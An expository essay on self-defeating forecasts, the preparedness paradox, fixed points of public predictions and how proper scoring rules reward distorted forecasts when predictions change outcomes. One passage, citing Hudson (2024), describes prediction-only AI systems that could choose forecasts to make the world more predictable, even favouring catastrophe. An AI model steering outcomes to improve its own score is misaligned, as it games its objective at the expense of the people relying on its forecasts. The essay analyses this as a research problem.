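# Self-defeating risk forecasts: how to score a warning that prevents the harm it predicts

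## Forecasts, warnings and the preparedness paradox

A self-defeating forecast makes itself inaccurate by causing people to act on it. A forecaster publishes a high probability of some harm, the people who can prevent it become alarmed and act, and the harm doesn't happen or is much smaller than expected. Forecasts of floods, epidemics, climate change and dangerous new technologies, including advanced AI, can all defeat themselves this way because their readers include people who can change the outcome. This makes the forecaster look like an alarmist. It can also make the forecast score badly, because forecasters are usually graded by comparing what they said with what happened.

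In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists warned about acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. Governments and industry acted, and both problems shrank considerably. In 2022 the American political commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that nobody talked about either problem any more, and took this as a sign that they had never been worth worrying about. But one would expect the same silence whether the danger had been imaginary or the repairs had worked, so it can't by itself favour either explanation.

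### What a forecaster can mean by a number

A forecast is a claim about how probable an event is. Suppose a hydrologist announces a 60% chance that the river will flood a town this spring. She might be making a pure prediction, which is her estimate all things considered. Or she might be warning the town that its levee is too low and that the chance of a flood is 60% unless people act to raise it. The researcher Stefan Schubert drew this distinction between predictions and warnings in 2016, while discussing how people think about threats to humanity's survival.

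Forecasts and warnings can both include a probability, so this report uses separate terms for the two probabilities. An unconditional forecast is the probability of the harm, accounting for every expected response. A no-action forecast is the probability of the harm if people do not take a stated set of protective actions. A warning that gives a probability is a no-action forecast.

Suppose the hydrologist gives a flood a 60% chance if the levee stays as it is and a 5% chance if the town raises it, and is 90% sure that the town will raise it. Her unconditional forecast is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.105, or about 10%. The 60% and the 10% come from the same beliefs and do not contradict each other. But if a reporter prints the 60% without the condition, readers will think she expects a flood, and when the spring passes without one she will seem to have been badly wrong about something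 she never claimed. Schubert thought that speakers themselves also slide between the conditional and unconditional meanings, often without noticing.

### Merton's bank and the prophecy that destroys itself

People have long observed that an announcement about the future can change it. In the Bible, the prophet Jonah ran away rather than announce the destruction of Nineveh, because he feared that its inhabitants would repent and God would forgive them. When he finally delivered the message, they repented and the city survived.

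The usual reference for the modern version is *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), in which the sociologist Robert K. Merton tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency brings depositors to the tellers' windows, the queue frightens others into joining it, and the bank fails. The rumour was false when it began, but people's belief in it made it true. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict about it.

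The parable is about prophecies that make themselves come true. In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes what people would otherwise have done so much that it does not come true. He called the type important but left it aside, and referred readers to his 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action for the general statement.

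A self-defeating forecast is Merton's suicidal prophecy expressed as a probability. Calling a forecast self-defeating means claiming that its publication changed what people did, and that their actions changed the probability of the harm. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. A grim forecast can also make the harm more likely, as when the reaction to the rumour about the bank caused it, or when members of a team decide that they cannot reach a goal and stop trying.

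The strength of this effect varies widely. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* lists forecasts that plausibly change the outcomes they predict, such as forecasts of natural disasters that lead governments to build dikes, or of new technologies that lead regulators to restrict them. At the other extreme, predictions about when the sun will swallow the Earth don't affect when it happens. Forecasts of football matches fall in between. Mohamed Salah knows that forecasters usually expect Liverpool to win, but he doesn't treat this as a reason to stop trying to score.

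Merton's parable also contains an error of judgement, which is easily confused with the causal story. Whoever spread the rumour will cite the bank's collapse as proof that they were right from the start, although the bank would have survived for many years without the rumour. Self-defeating forecasts invite the reverse error, in which onlookers cite the absence of a disaster as proof that there was nothing to prevent.

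### The preparedness paradox, and Rose's prevention paradox

The preparedness paradox is the mistaken belief that preparation was needless, held because the preparation worked and little harm followed. It can occur without any forecast. If a health service quietly contains an outbreak while it is still small, there are no mass deaths or economic collapse, and so no obvious evidence that the preparation was worth the money. A forecast can also defeat itself without producing the paradox, if the public remembers what the forecast prompted people to do.

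The term applies only if the belief is mistaken, which people who use it tend to overlook. Suppose the town raises its levee and the river then crests a metre below the top of the old one. Residents who say that the new earthworks made no difference that spring are correct. The hydrologist's 60% may still have been sound, since it left a 40% chance of this outcome. Anyone who accuses a sceptic of the preparedness paradox is therefore making a claim about what would have happened without the preparation, and needs evidence for it. For example, critics called the repairs made before the year 2000 computer problem an overreaction. Whether that criticism is an instance of the paradox depends on what unrepaired computers would have done.

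The phrase "preparedness paradox" has not always had this meaning. General Omar Bradley used it as early as July 1949, before a United States Senate subcommittee considering a toll crossing of San Francisco Bay. He meant a budget dilemma in which a country may bankrupt itself by spending too much on its military, but will have an army that can't do its job if it spends too little. In 2014 Aino Ruggiero and Marita Vos applied the phrase to terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, where the aim of preparing the public to act coexists with a lack of trust in the public's ability to act. The consultancy Roland Berger used it differently in 2017, after surveying aerospace and defence executives. Almost two thirds of them felt well prepared for geopolitical changes, which they could do nothing about, but they felt unprepared for technological changes, which they could influence.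 The current sense became common with the COVID-19 pandemic. An old quotation containing the phrase is therefore poor evidence that its author had noticed the error about successful prevention.

Because of this error, people who live behind a levee come to think of their land as free of floods and build on the floodplain, so a later failure does more damage. Good protection also lengthens the time between disasters, so fewer people remember the last one. Whoever defends the budget must then weigh a known expense this year against a benefit that nobody can see.

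During the pandemic many people called this the "prevention paradox", but that term already referred to a different idea in public health. In 1981 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described how most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, simply because there are so many of them. If 1,000 people have a 10% risk and 99,000 have a 0.5% risk, the small group produces 100 cases and the large one 495. The risk of Down syndrome, for example, rises with the mother's age, yet most babies with the condition have younger mothers, at least in populations where most women have their children young. Rose's paradox is about whom a prevention programme should try to reach, not about forecasts or misjudging whether prevention was necessary.

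### Do forecasters expect people to sleepwalk?

Schubert separated predictions from warnings to explain what he saw as forecasters' tendency to underrate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. He called it sleepwalk bias, because these forecasters assume that people will sleepwalk into the disaster. His examples included Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would not act to avert a bloody revolution, and predictions of environmental ruin and exhausted resources. In the hydrologist's terms, a forecaster with this bias gives an unconditional forecast that is too close to the no-action forecast.

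Schubert proposed two causes. Extending a trend is much easier than reasoning about how people will act to stop it. People also confuse warnings with predictions, and a sound warning looks far too pessimistic when taken for a prediction. He added that a speaker may have a reason to encourage this confusion. "If nobody acts, there will be a disaster" does not alarm people much, since everybody knows that somebody will act. A flat prediction of disaster alarms them more, so someone who wants to prevent the harm may predict it outright, hoping to be proved wrong. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* similarly claims that climate scientists sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers because they worry that a forecast which allowed for society's response would calm the fears that drive it. Both accounts of motive are plausible guesses, but neither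 essay offers data for them.

Readers who replied to Schubert questioned the evidence for the bias. One objected that establishing it would require gathering a representative sample of warnings and checking how they turned out, whereas the discussion had only produced examples. Examples are easy to find on both sides, since the Second World War, the decimation of major fisheries and the near disappearance of the American chestnut were not averted. Readers disagreed about whether climate change belonged on this second list.

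Some entries on the list of averted disasters look doubtful too. A reader cited the cartoonist Scott Adams's claim that humanity finds a way out of every slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Adams's examples included Malthus's famine and nuclear war. But Malthus argued that food would run out if population grew without limit, and he said such growth was avoidable, so he had issued a warning and not a failed prediction. The Cold War brought several close brushes with a nuclear launch and ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly fell apart, which is hard to describe as people seeing a danger and finding a way around it. Another reader suspected that many famous alarms were hysteria to begin with, in which case there was no disaster to avert.

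Schubert's claim was weaker than Adams's. He held that the bias gives some reason to be less pessimistic about future disasters, though other reasons might outweigh it, and that specialists in existential risk might already have corrected for it, or even overcorrected. He also warned that his argument should not make people relax, since optimistic forecasts can defeat themselves too. After the replies, he suggested that sleepwalking is more likely when people cannot see the disaster in time or can do little once they see it, and that forecasters don't distinguish enough between these cases and others. That seems right, but it leaves the size of the bias unknown. Even a proper sample would not be enough to measure it, because someone would have to judge, for each disaster that did not happen, whether the response had prevented it.

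### What it means to score a forecast

Forecasting researchers grade probabilities with scoring rules, formulas that turn a forecast and an outcome into a number. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the Brier score in 1950, and the decision researcher J. Frank Yates called it by far the most widely used rule for summarising how well a collection of forecasts corresponds to events. For a single yes-or-no event, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast of a flood scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the flood happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

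Calibration is a separate test, and it needs many forecasts. About 60% of the events that a forecaster gave a 60% chance should happen. A forecaster can pass this test while knowing almost nothing. If it rains on five of ten days, somebody who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.25. Somebody who says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one is not calibrated, since it rained on all of the 90% days, but their forecasts are more useful and have a better score of 0.01.

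The Brier score attracted theorists because it rewards honesty. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) considers a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance and is scored on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference. Announcing 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Announcing 65% lowers it to 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.47, and the expected penalty keeps falling as the forecaster exaggerates further, reaching 0.40 at 100%. With squared differences, the forecaster does best by announcing 60%, which gives an expected penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.2425 for announcing 65%.

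The general reason takes one line of algebra. If the forecaster believes p and announces x, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The announcement affects only the last term, which has its minimum, zero, when x equals p. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) calls a rule strictly proper if the honest report has a better expected score than every other report. The Brier score is strictly proper.

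All of this assumes that the forecaster cannot influence p. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) recalled his 1956 paper, which asked how to pay a weatherman so that he would reveal his actual probabilities. Weather fits the assumption well because forecasts don't change it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that proper scoring rules give experts an incentive to report their beliefs accurately on the assumption that predictions cannot influence outcomes, and that earlier work generally made this assumption. If the town acts on the hydrologist's bulletins, p depends on x, and the algebra no longer shows that honest reporting earns the best expected score.

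The response function is the rule that gives the true probability of the harm for each forecast that might be published. If the hydrologist publishes 60%, say, the town raises its levee and the probability of a flood falls to 5%. If she publishes 5%, the council leaves the levee alone and the probability stays at 60%. Publishing either number makes the other one accurate. Some figure in between may still be accurate after the town has reacted to it (a fixed point), but she might reasonably hesitate to publish it if it would leave the town with a lower levee than a 60% forecast would. If she publishes 60% and no flood comes, her Brier score is 0.36. A rival who read her bulletin and privately wrote down 5% scores 0.0025, which is far better, but his forecast is accurate only because she published hers. Ranking him above her is fair if the task was to predict whether the town would flood, but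 odd if it was to tell the town what it needed to know.

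## When a public forecast can still be accurate

A hydrologist who tries to allow for the town's reaction seems to face endless revisions, since publishing 60% makes 5% accurate and publishing 5% makes 60% accurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern raised a similar worry in his 1928 thesis, arguing that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can negate themselves.

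In separate 1954 papers, Grunberg and Modigliani and Herbert Simon used equations to ask whether a forecast can already allow for people's reaction to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered the price of a commodity whose suppliers read the price forecast. Simon considered elections whose voters read the polls.

### The curve and the diagonal

Write the response function as r(f), where f is the published forecast. A fixed point is then a forecast for which r(f) = f.

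A graph can show why a fixed point exists when the response function has no breaks. The horizontal axis is the published forecast and the vertical axis is the resulting true probability, both from 0 to 1. The response function is a curve running from the left edge of this square to the right edge. The forecast equals the true probability along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so the curve has a fixed point wherever it meets the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal because the true probability can't be less than 0, and ends on or below it because the true probability can't be more than 1. A curve without breaks must therefore meet the diagonal at least once.

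Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology that extends this conclusion to any number of quantities forecast at once. The theorem requires that the quantities have limits and that the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Suppose that a more alarming flood forecast persuades more households to put up barriers, so that the true risk is

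r(f) = 0.40 − 0.30f.

The no-action forecast is 40%, and publishing a forecast f lowers the risk to 0.40 − 0.30f. An accurate published forecast must therefore satisfy f = 0.40 − 0.30f, so f = 0.40 / 1.30, or about 0.31. If the hydrologist publishes 31%, enough households respond to bring the risk down to 31%. She could also reach this figure by repeatedly revising her forecast to match the risk that would follow from publishing it. Publishing 40% makes 28% accurate, publishing 28% makes 31.6% accurate, and the next two corrections are 30.5% and 30.8%. Each error is three tenths the size of the last, so this regress converges on about 31%. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani later complained that Roger Buck had misunderstood their theorem, and noted that his account began from the infinite regress that had originally made people doubt correct public prediction.

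The theorem guarantees that an accurate forecast exists but does not provide a way to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe them. In the flood example, if households take the forecast half as seriously, the risk becomes 0.40 − 0.15f and the accurate forecast rises from 31% to 35%. A hydrologist who wrongly assumed full belief would publish 31%, but the actual risk would be about 35%.

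Perdomo shows that a forecaster doesn't need this knowledge if she can publish many forecasts and observe the outcomes. He adapts algorithms that stay calibrated even against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. The remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many cases. That is practical for a school system that makes predictions about thousands of students, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

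### A threshold can leave no accurate number

Suppose that a single council decides about the levee, and that it acts only if the published forecast exceeds 20%. The risk of a flood is 40% if the council does nothing and 2% if it acts. If the hydrologist publishes 40%, the council acts and the true risk is 2%, but if she publishes 2%, the council does nothing and the true risk is 40%. Every number she could publish is wrong by more than 18 percentage points. Even a forecast of 20% is 20 points too low, and 21% is 19 points too high. On the drawing, the curve jumps from well above the diagonal to well below it, so the two never meet.

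Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, define a forecast that influences its outcome as correct if it equals the probability distribution of the outcome that results from issuing it. In their Covid-19 example, no forecast is correct. Policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%. Distancing is certain to prevent the outbreak, and without it many cases are certain. Any forecast of 50% or less therefore leads to an outbreak, and any higher forecast prevents one. Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem by forecasting separately for each policy. They also mention Covid-19 forecasters who looked only a short way ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect.

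Perdomo proposes randomising the forecast instead. Suppose the hydrologist serves many towns like this one, and publishes 20% for about 49% of them and 21% for the rest. Her average forecast is then 20.5%. The first group does nothing and the second group acts, so the average risk across all the towns is also 20.5%. Anyone who treats 20% and 21% as practically the same forecast will find her perfectly calibrated. But her forecast for each town is still off by about 20 points, and the towns that go without a better levee are chosen at random.

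Perdomo acknowledges this weakness. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if it is higher, so no single forecast is accurate. Choosing randomly between 50% and slightly more than 50% is accurate on average, but it explains none of the variation in outcomes, since every forecast is about 50% and about half the events occur. A forecast of 0% would be off by one point, but it would leave readers with little doubt about the outcome, since the event would have only a 1% chance.

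### What a fixed point near the threshold means

Few councils are so predictable. Suppose the council's trigger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 15% and 25%, so that its chance of acting rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the forecast crosses that range. Within the range the true risk is

r(f) = 0.40 − 3.8(f − 0.15).

This response is steep but has no breaks, and the accurate forecast is f = 0.97 / 4.8, or 20.2%. At that figure the council has a 52% chance of acting, and 0.48 × 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.02 comes to 0.202. The same calculation applies if the council has a definite trigger that the hydrologist doesn't know. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a forecaster can average anything she is uncertain about into the response function. Her accurate forecast would then depend on her not knowing the trigger, and would disappear if somebody told her what it was.

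A forecaster doesn't reach this fixed point by repeatedly changing the forecast to match the risk that results from publishing it. If a hydrologist publishes 21%, the accurate figure becomes 17.2%. If she then publishes 17.2%, it becomes 31.6%, and further revisions give 2%, then 40%, after which the figure keeps alternating between 2% and 40%.

The accurate 20.2% is also nearly useless to the council. The town never faces a 20% risk, because the risk is 40% if the council doesn't act and 2% if it does. If the risk without action were 80%, the accurate forecast would rise only to 22.4%. If instead the council became more cautious and its range of triggers fell by ten points, the accurate forecast would drop to 12.3%, even with the same river and levee. The forecast depends mostly on the council's trigger, which the council presumably knows already.

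### Are thresholds a rare pathology?

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes forecasts that can't be accurate because a high forecast makes the event less likely and a low one makes it more likely. The households with their barriers respond in the same way, yet an accurate forecast exists for them. A reader of the paper made this objection and argued that a fixed point must exist whenever the response is continuous. The reader allowed two kinds of exception. One is a forecast that names a category, such as the winner of an election, instead of giving a number. The other is a discontinuous response, as when a friend sets out to thwart your forecast of your own half-marathon time. The reader called these "pathological cases", quite unlike a forecast of degrees of warming.

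In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, John D. Barrow of the University of Sussex wrote that Simon's argument was invalid because Brouwer's theorem can't apply to discrete things like choices. Barrow is right that individual votes are discrete, but a candidate's probability of winning can still vary smoothly with the published poll if many voters react to it at different points. His objection is stronger when one body makes one decision, as the council does.

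Even then, a threshold doesn't always rule out an accurate forecast. In the council's case, if the trigger were 50%, a forecast of 40% would be accurate, since nobody would act on it. If the trigger were 1%, a forecast of 2% would be accurate, since the council would act and the risk would be 2%. If the trigger stayed at 20% but the levee works only cut the risk from 40% to 30%, a forecast of 30% would be accurate. An accurate forecast is impossible only when the trigger lies between the risk with action and the risk without it.

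Unfortunately, a sensible authority would put its trigger there, because it would want to act on a risk of 40% and would tolerate a remaining risk of 2%. So we should expect the failure when a public body follows a fixed rule, takes its number from the published forecast and has a remedy that works. An alert level or law that obliges a city to evacuate once the official forecast passes a stated figure would have this form. Officials with discretion would make the jump less abrupt. A trigger tied to the measured height of the river would avoid it, because publishing a forecast doesn't change the river's height.

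Perdomo regards settings with thresholds as common. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed level, and medical protocols often tie a treatment to a cut-off in predicted risk. Most earlier theory on predictions that change outcomes excluded such rules by assuming a continuous response. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even without such rules, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in otherwise well-behaved economies unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

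The reader seems right about global warming, where many governments, firms and households react by different amounts and at different times. "Pathological" is the wrong word for a warning addressed to one authority that follows a rule.

### Several accurate forecasts at once

A curve can also cross the diagonal more than once. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank, whose depositors read the newspaper. In their example the true probability is

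r(f) = f − 1.5(f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. If the newspaper publishes 10%, depositors are calm enough that the probability of a run is 10%, and if it publishes 90%, they are frightened enough that it is 90%. The 60% forecast is unstable. A forecast of 50% makes the true probability 47.6%, and a forecast of 70% makes it 71.8%, so a newspaper that missed 60% and kept correcting its forecast would move further away, towards 10% or 90%.

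There can't be two fixed points if a higher forecast always lowers the risk, since a falling curve crosses a rising diagonal only once. Between two fixed points, the true probability must rise, on average, as fast as the forecast. There is exactly one fixed point if any change in the forecast changes the true probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that amount. Oesterheld and colleagues use this condition. Risk forecasts can break it when alarm does harm because people panic or give up.

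Palacio-Vera traces the difference to how people respond to what they expect others to do. He calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite, like drivers who avoid the road they think will be crowded, and "trackers" if they do the same, like depositors in a bank run. In his model, if a significant proportion of a group are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if forecasters don't know how much the public believes them. This is a weaker requirement than Grunberg and Modigliani's. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster completely, a correct public forecast is possible even when no correct private one is, because the announcement creates the expectation that makes it true.

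Accuracy therefore can't determine which forecast the newspaper should print. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both pass any test of accuracy, but anyone with money in the bank would strongly prefer 10%. Merton's depositors were in this position, because a different belief about the same sound bank would also have proved correct.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

An accurate forecast can lead to a worse outcome than an inaccurate one, even when there is only one fixed point. Households who read the accurate forecast of 31% face a 31% risk of flooding. If the hydrologist had published her no-action figure of 40% without saying that it assumed no action, the risk would have fallen to 28% and her forecast would have been wrong.

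A more troubling case arises in medicine, where a prediction can cause harm and still look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped and still gives it to those it doesn't help.

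As an invented example, suppose that the two groups are the same size, that 60% of patients with slow tumours survive six months with or without treatment, and that 40% of patients with fast tumours survive with treatment and 20% without. A common measure of such a model is its discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The hospital would see this rise from 0.60 before the change to 0.71 afterwards, because the model's low predictions for patients with fast tumours contributed to some of their deaths.

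A calibration check would expose the problem here, since the model gave patients with fast tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that good calibration doesn't show a model is worth using. If a model is well calibrated on past patients and stays well calibrated after doctors start using it, then either the treatments didn't change or they changed only for patients on whom they had no effect. Similarly, if the hydrologist's no-action forecast of 40% remains accurate after she publishes it, then publishing it made no difference to the risk.

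Conversely, a medical forecast can defeat itself. Suppose no patients received a drug that prevents heart attacks until doctors began giving it to those a model rated as high risk. Those patients then have fewer heart attacks, so the model separates high-risk from low-risk patients less well than before. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might therefore withdraw it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and where historically either everyone or no one received the treatment. When they simulated that setting, they found harmful models with improved discrimination under assumptions that seem ordinary, without extreme treatment effects. They criticise American and European guidance on medical AI for focusing on predictive performance when it calls for monitoring of models in use. They prefer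 to test a model with a trial that gives a random group of caregivers access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

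## What scoring rules reward when the forecast changes the outcome

The hydrologist has to publish a forecast, and the council will raise its levee only if that forecast exceeds 20%. The risk of a flood is 40% if the council does nothing and 2% if it acts, so no forecast she publishes can be accurate. Suppose her employer grades her by the Brier score, where lower is better, and she wants the best grade she can get. She can calculate the expected score of any forecast from these numbers.

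| Published forecast | What the council does | True risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | nothing | 40% | 0.384 |
| 20% | nothing | 40% | 0.280 |
| 21% | raises the levee | 2% | 0.056 |
| 40% | raises the levee | 2% | 0.164 |

The score for the 40% forecast, for example, has two parts. One is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.020, which she can't avoid because nobody knows whether the flood will come. The other is (0.40 − 0.02)² = 0.144, because her forecast is 38 points too high.

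The 21% forecast scores best of these, and 20.1% would score slightly better. But nobody believes the risk is 21%. The hydrologist thinks it is 40% if the council does nothing and 2% if it acts, and she would score much worse if she published either figure.

### The free-riding sceptic

Suppose the hydrologist publishes 40%, the council starts work on the levee, and a sceptic writes 2% in his private notebook. His expected score is 0.020 and hers is 0.164. His notebook can't affect the river or the council, so under ordinary scoring he does best by writing down what he believes.

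Like the rival who privately wrote down 5%, he scores well because her warning led the council to act. If the council had read his notebook instead, it would have left the levee alone, and his expected score would have been 0.384. His score is the same whether he foresaw that the council would act or simply thinks the river is harmless, because he writes 2% either way. An employer who hired by score alone could therefore end up with a forecaster who is badly wrong about the river.

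Forecasting a low risk scores well only while enough other forecasters give a high one. Suppose the council reads ten forecasts and acts if their average exceeds 20%. If five forecasters say 40% and five say 2%, the average is 21% and the council acts. The five who said 2% have expected scores of 0.020, and the other five have 0.164. If a sixth forecaster switches to 2% to get the better (lower) score, the average falls to 17.2%, the council does nothing, and everyone who said 2% has an expected score of 0.384.

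### Rewarding whatever is easiest to predict

The hydrologist's 21% was dishonest, but by luck it did the town no harm, since the council still acted. The expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (x − p)², where x is the forecast and p is the true probability. A forecaster who can influence p can reduce both terms. Making the outcome more certain reduces the first term, and certain disaster reduces it as much as certain safety.

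Suppose the river is 99% likely to flood the town if the council does nothing and 40% likely if it acts, and that the council acts only on forecasts above 60%. A forecast of 61% leads to action and has an expected Brier score of 0.284, where lower is better. A forecast of 60% leads to inaction, makes the flood almost certain, and has an expected score of 0.162. The Brier score therefore rewards the forecaster for keeping the forecast just low enough that the council does not act.

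Like the Brier score, every other strictly proper scoring rule gives better expected scores when the true probabilities are more extreme, as Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Hudson is concerned with AI systems that only make predictions, which some researchers have proposed as a safer design than systems that pursue goals. If such a system chose its predictions to maximise its expected score, it could make the world more predictable. In the worst case, it could favour predictions that lead to catastrophe, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

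The same incentive exists without a threshold. In the earlier example of households that put up flood barriers, publishing f made the true risk 0.40 − 0.30f, and the only accurate forecast was about 30.8%, which has an expected score of 0.2130. The hydrologist gets her best expected score, 0.2109, by publishing 34.4% instead, though the improvement is slight. The risk then falls to 29.7%, so her forecast exaggerates it by almost five points.

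Small exaggerations improve her score because errors are squared. If she raises her forecast by one point from the accurate figure, the error adds less than 0.0002 to her score. But the extra alarm also lowers the risk by 0.3 points, which moves the outcome closer to certainty and reduces the unavoidable part of her score by about 0.001. Further exaggeration stops helping when her error equals the steepness of the households' response multiplied by the distance between her forecast and 50%, which here is 0.3 × 15.6, or 4.7 points. The accurate forecast would score best only if the households ignored her or if it happened to be exactly 50%.

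Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any strictly proper rule, the outcome can respond to the forecast in such a way that exactly one forecast is accurate but another scores better. This can happen even if the world damps the forecaster's influence, as in the household example. They also prove that if a smooth response is drawn at random from a broad range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is almost surely inaccurate. So exceptions like the 50% case are coincidences, though this result doesn't show how large the errors are.

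For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting true risk is at most half the steepness of the response. That gap can still be serious. Suppose a rumour of a shortage makes people hoard, so that a forecast of f produces a true risk of 0.10 + 0.20f. The accurate forecast is 12.5%, with an expected score of 0.109. But the best-scoring forecast is 0%, with an expected score of 0.100 (lower is better), even though the true risk is then 10%.

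Oesterheld and colleagues simulated straight-line responses to yes-or-no forecasts, and the worst errors reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5. They also simulated 948 random responses with five possible outcomes. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These are toy models, and nobody knows how steep real responses to risk forecasts are.

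### Better scoring rules for two outcomes, but not for three

A different scoring rule can shrink the error. For any proper rule, let G(p) be the payment an honest forecaster expects if she believes the probability is p. The slope of G measures how much she gains as the event becomes more likely, and its curvature measures how much she loses by misreporting. The error in the forecast that maximizes her expected payment equals the slope of G divided by its curvature, multiplied by how steeply the event's probability changes with the forecast. The designer therefore wants a G whose curvature is large relative to its slope.

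With the exponential function G(p) = e^(Kp), the slope divided by the curvature is 1/K for every p, so the designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a large enough K. For the households, K = 30 keeps the error to 0.3/30, or one percentage point. The hydrologist's highest-scoring forecast is then 30%, which produces a true risk of 31%. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules of this kind to prove that, if an event has two outcomes and there is a limit to how steeply its probability changes with the forecast, a scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an accurate one.

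The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. With K = 30, the penalty for the same small misreport is about 148 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. If the response could be as steep as 1, the same accuracy would need K = 100, and the ratio would be about 17 million. An employer would have to pay an expert huge sums to be careful at some probabilities and almost nothing at others. Every rule that achieves this accuracy has the same problem, even if the probabilities always lie between a quarter and three quarters.

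The exponential rule also favours some accurate forecasts over others. In the newspaper example, where a forecast of a bank run could be accurate at 10%, 60% or 90%, e^(Kp) is largest at 90%, so the newspaper scores highest with the forecast that frightens the depositors. Defining p as the probability that the bank escapes a run would give the 10% forecast the highest score instead, but the designer would have to know in advance which outcome to favour.

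These rules don't help with the council, because its response jumps and so has no limit on its steepness. They also fail for more than two outcomes, as in a flood bulletin that distinguishes no flood, a minor flood and a severe one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given steepness. For small amounts of influence, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to the influence.

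Another approach is to give each forecaster very little influence. In a model of a prediction market, the same researchers find that if each trader has only a small weight, the market price ends up close to an accurate forecast. Like the sceptic with his notebook, each trader then has almost no effect on the outcome, and so gains little by trying to change it. But this works only if an accurate forecast exists, and under the council's threshold none does.

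### Lying about the action not taken

The hydrologist could instead report a 40% risk if the council does nothing and a 2% risk if it acts. Both forecasts can be accurate, because neither depends on what she publishes. But the council will either act or not, so her employer can score only one of the forecasts.

Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm to show how scoring a forecast that changes the outcome can reward a lie. A decision-maker will choose whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% for the first action and 25% for the second. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second. The 25% forecast for that action is accurate, and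 its expected score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.19, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The false 20% forecast goes untested because the decision-maker doesn't take the first action.

The lie could do much more harm in the town that faces a 99% risk without works and a 40% risk with them. If the hydrologist is honest, the council acts and her expected score is 0.24. If she says that the works would not help at all, the council does not pay for them, the flood almost certainly comes, and her 99% forecast has an expected score of about 0.01, which would make her record look excellent.

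Boeken and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for ordinary scoring rules, which use only the outcome and the forecast for the action taken. The theorem assumes the favourable case, where publishing a forecast doesn't change the true outcome probabilities for each action. The decision-maker may use a definite rule to choose an action from the forecast, or may always give every action some chance of being chosen. The scoring rule has to work for every way the forecast could affect that choice.

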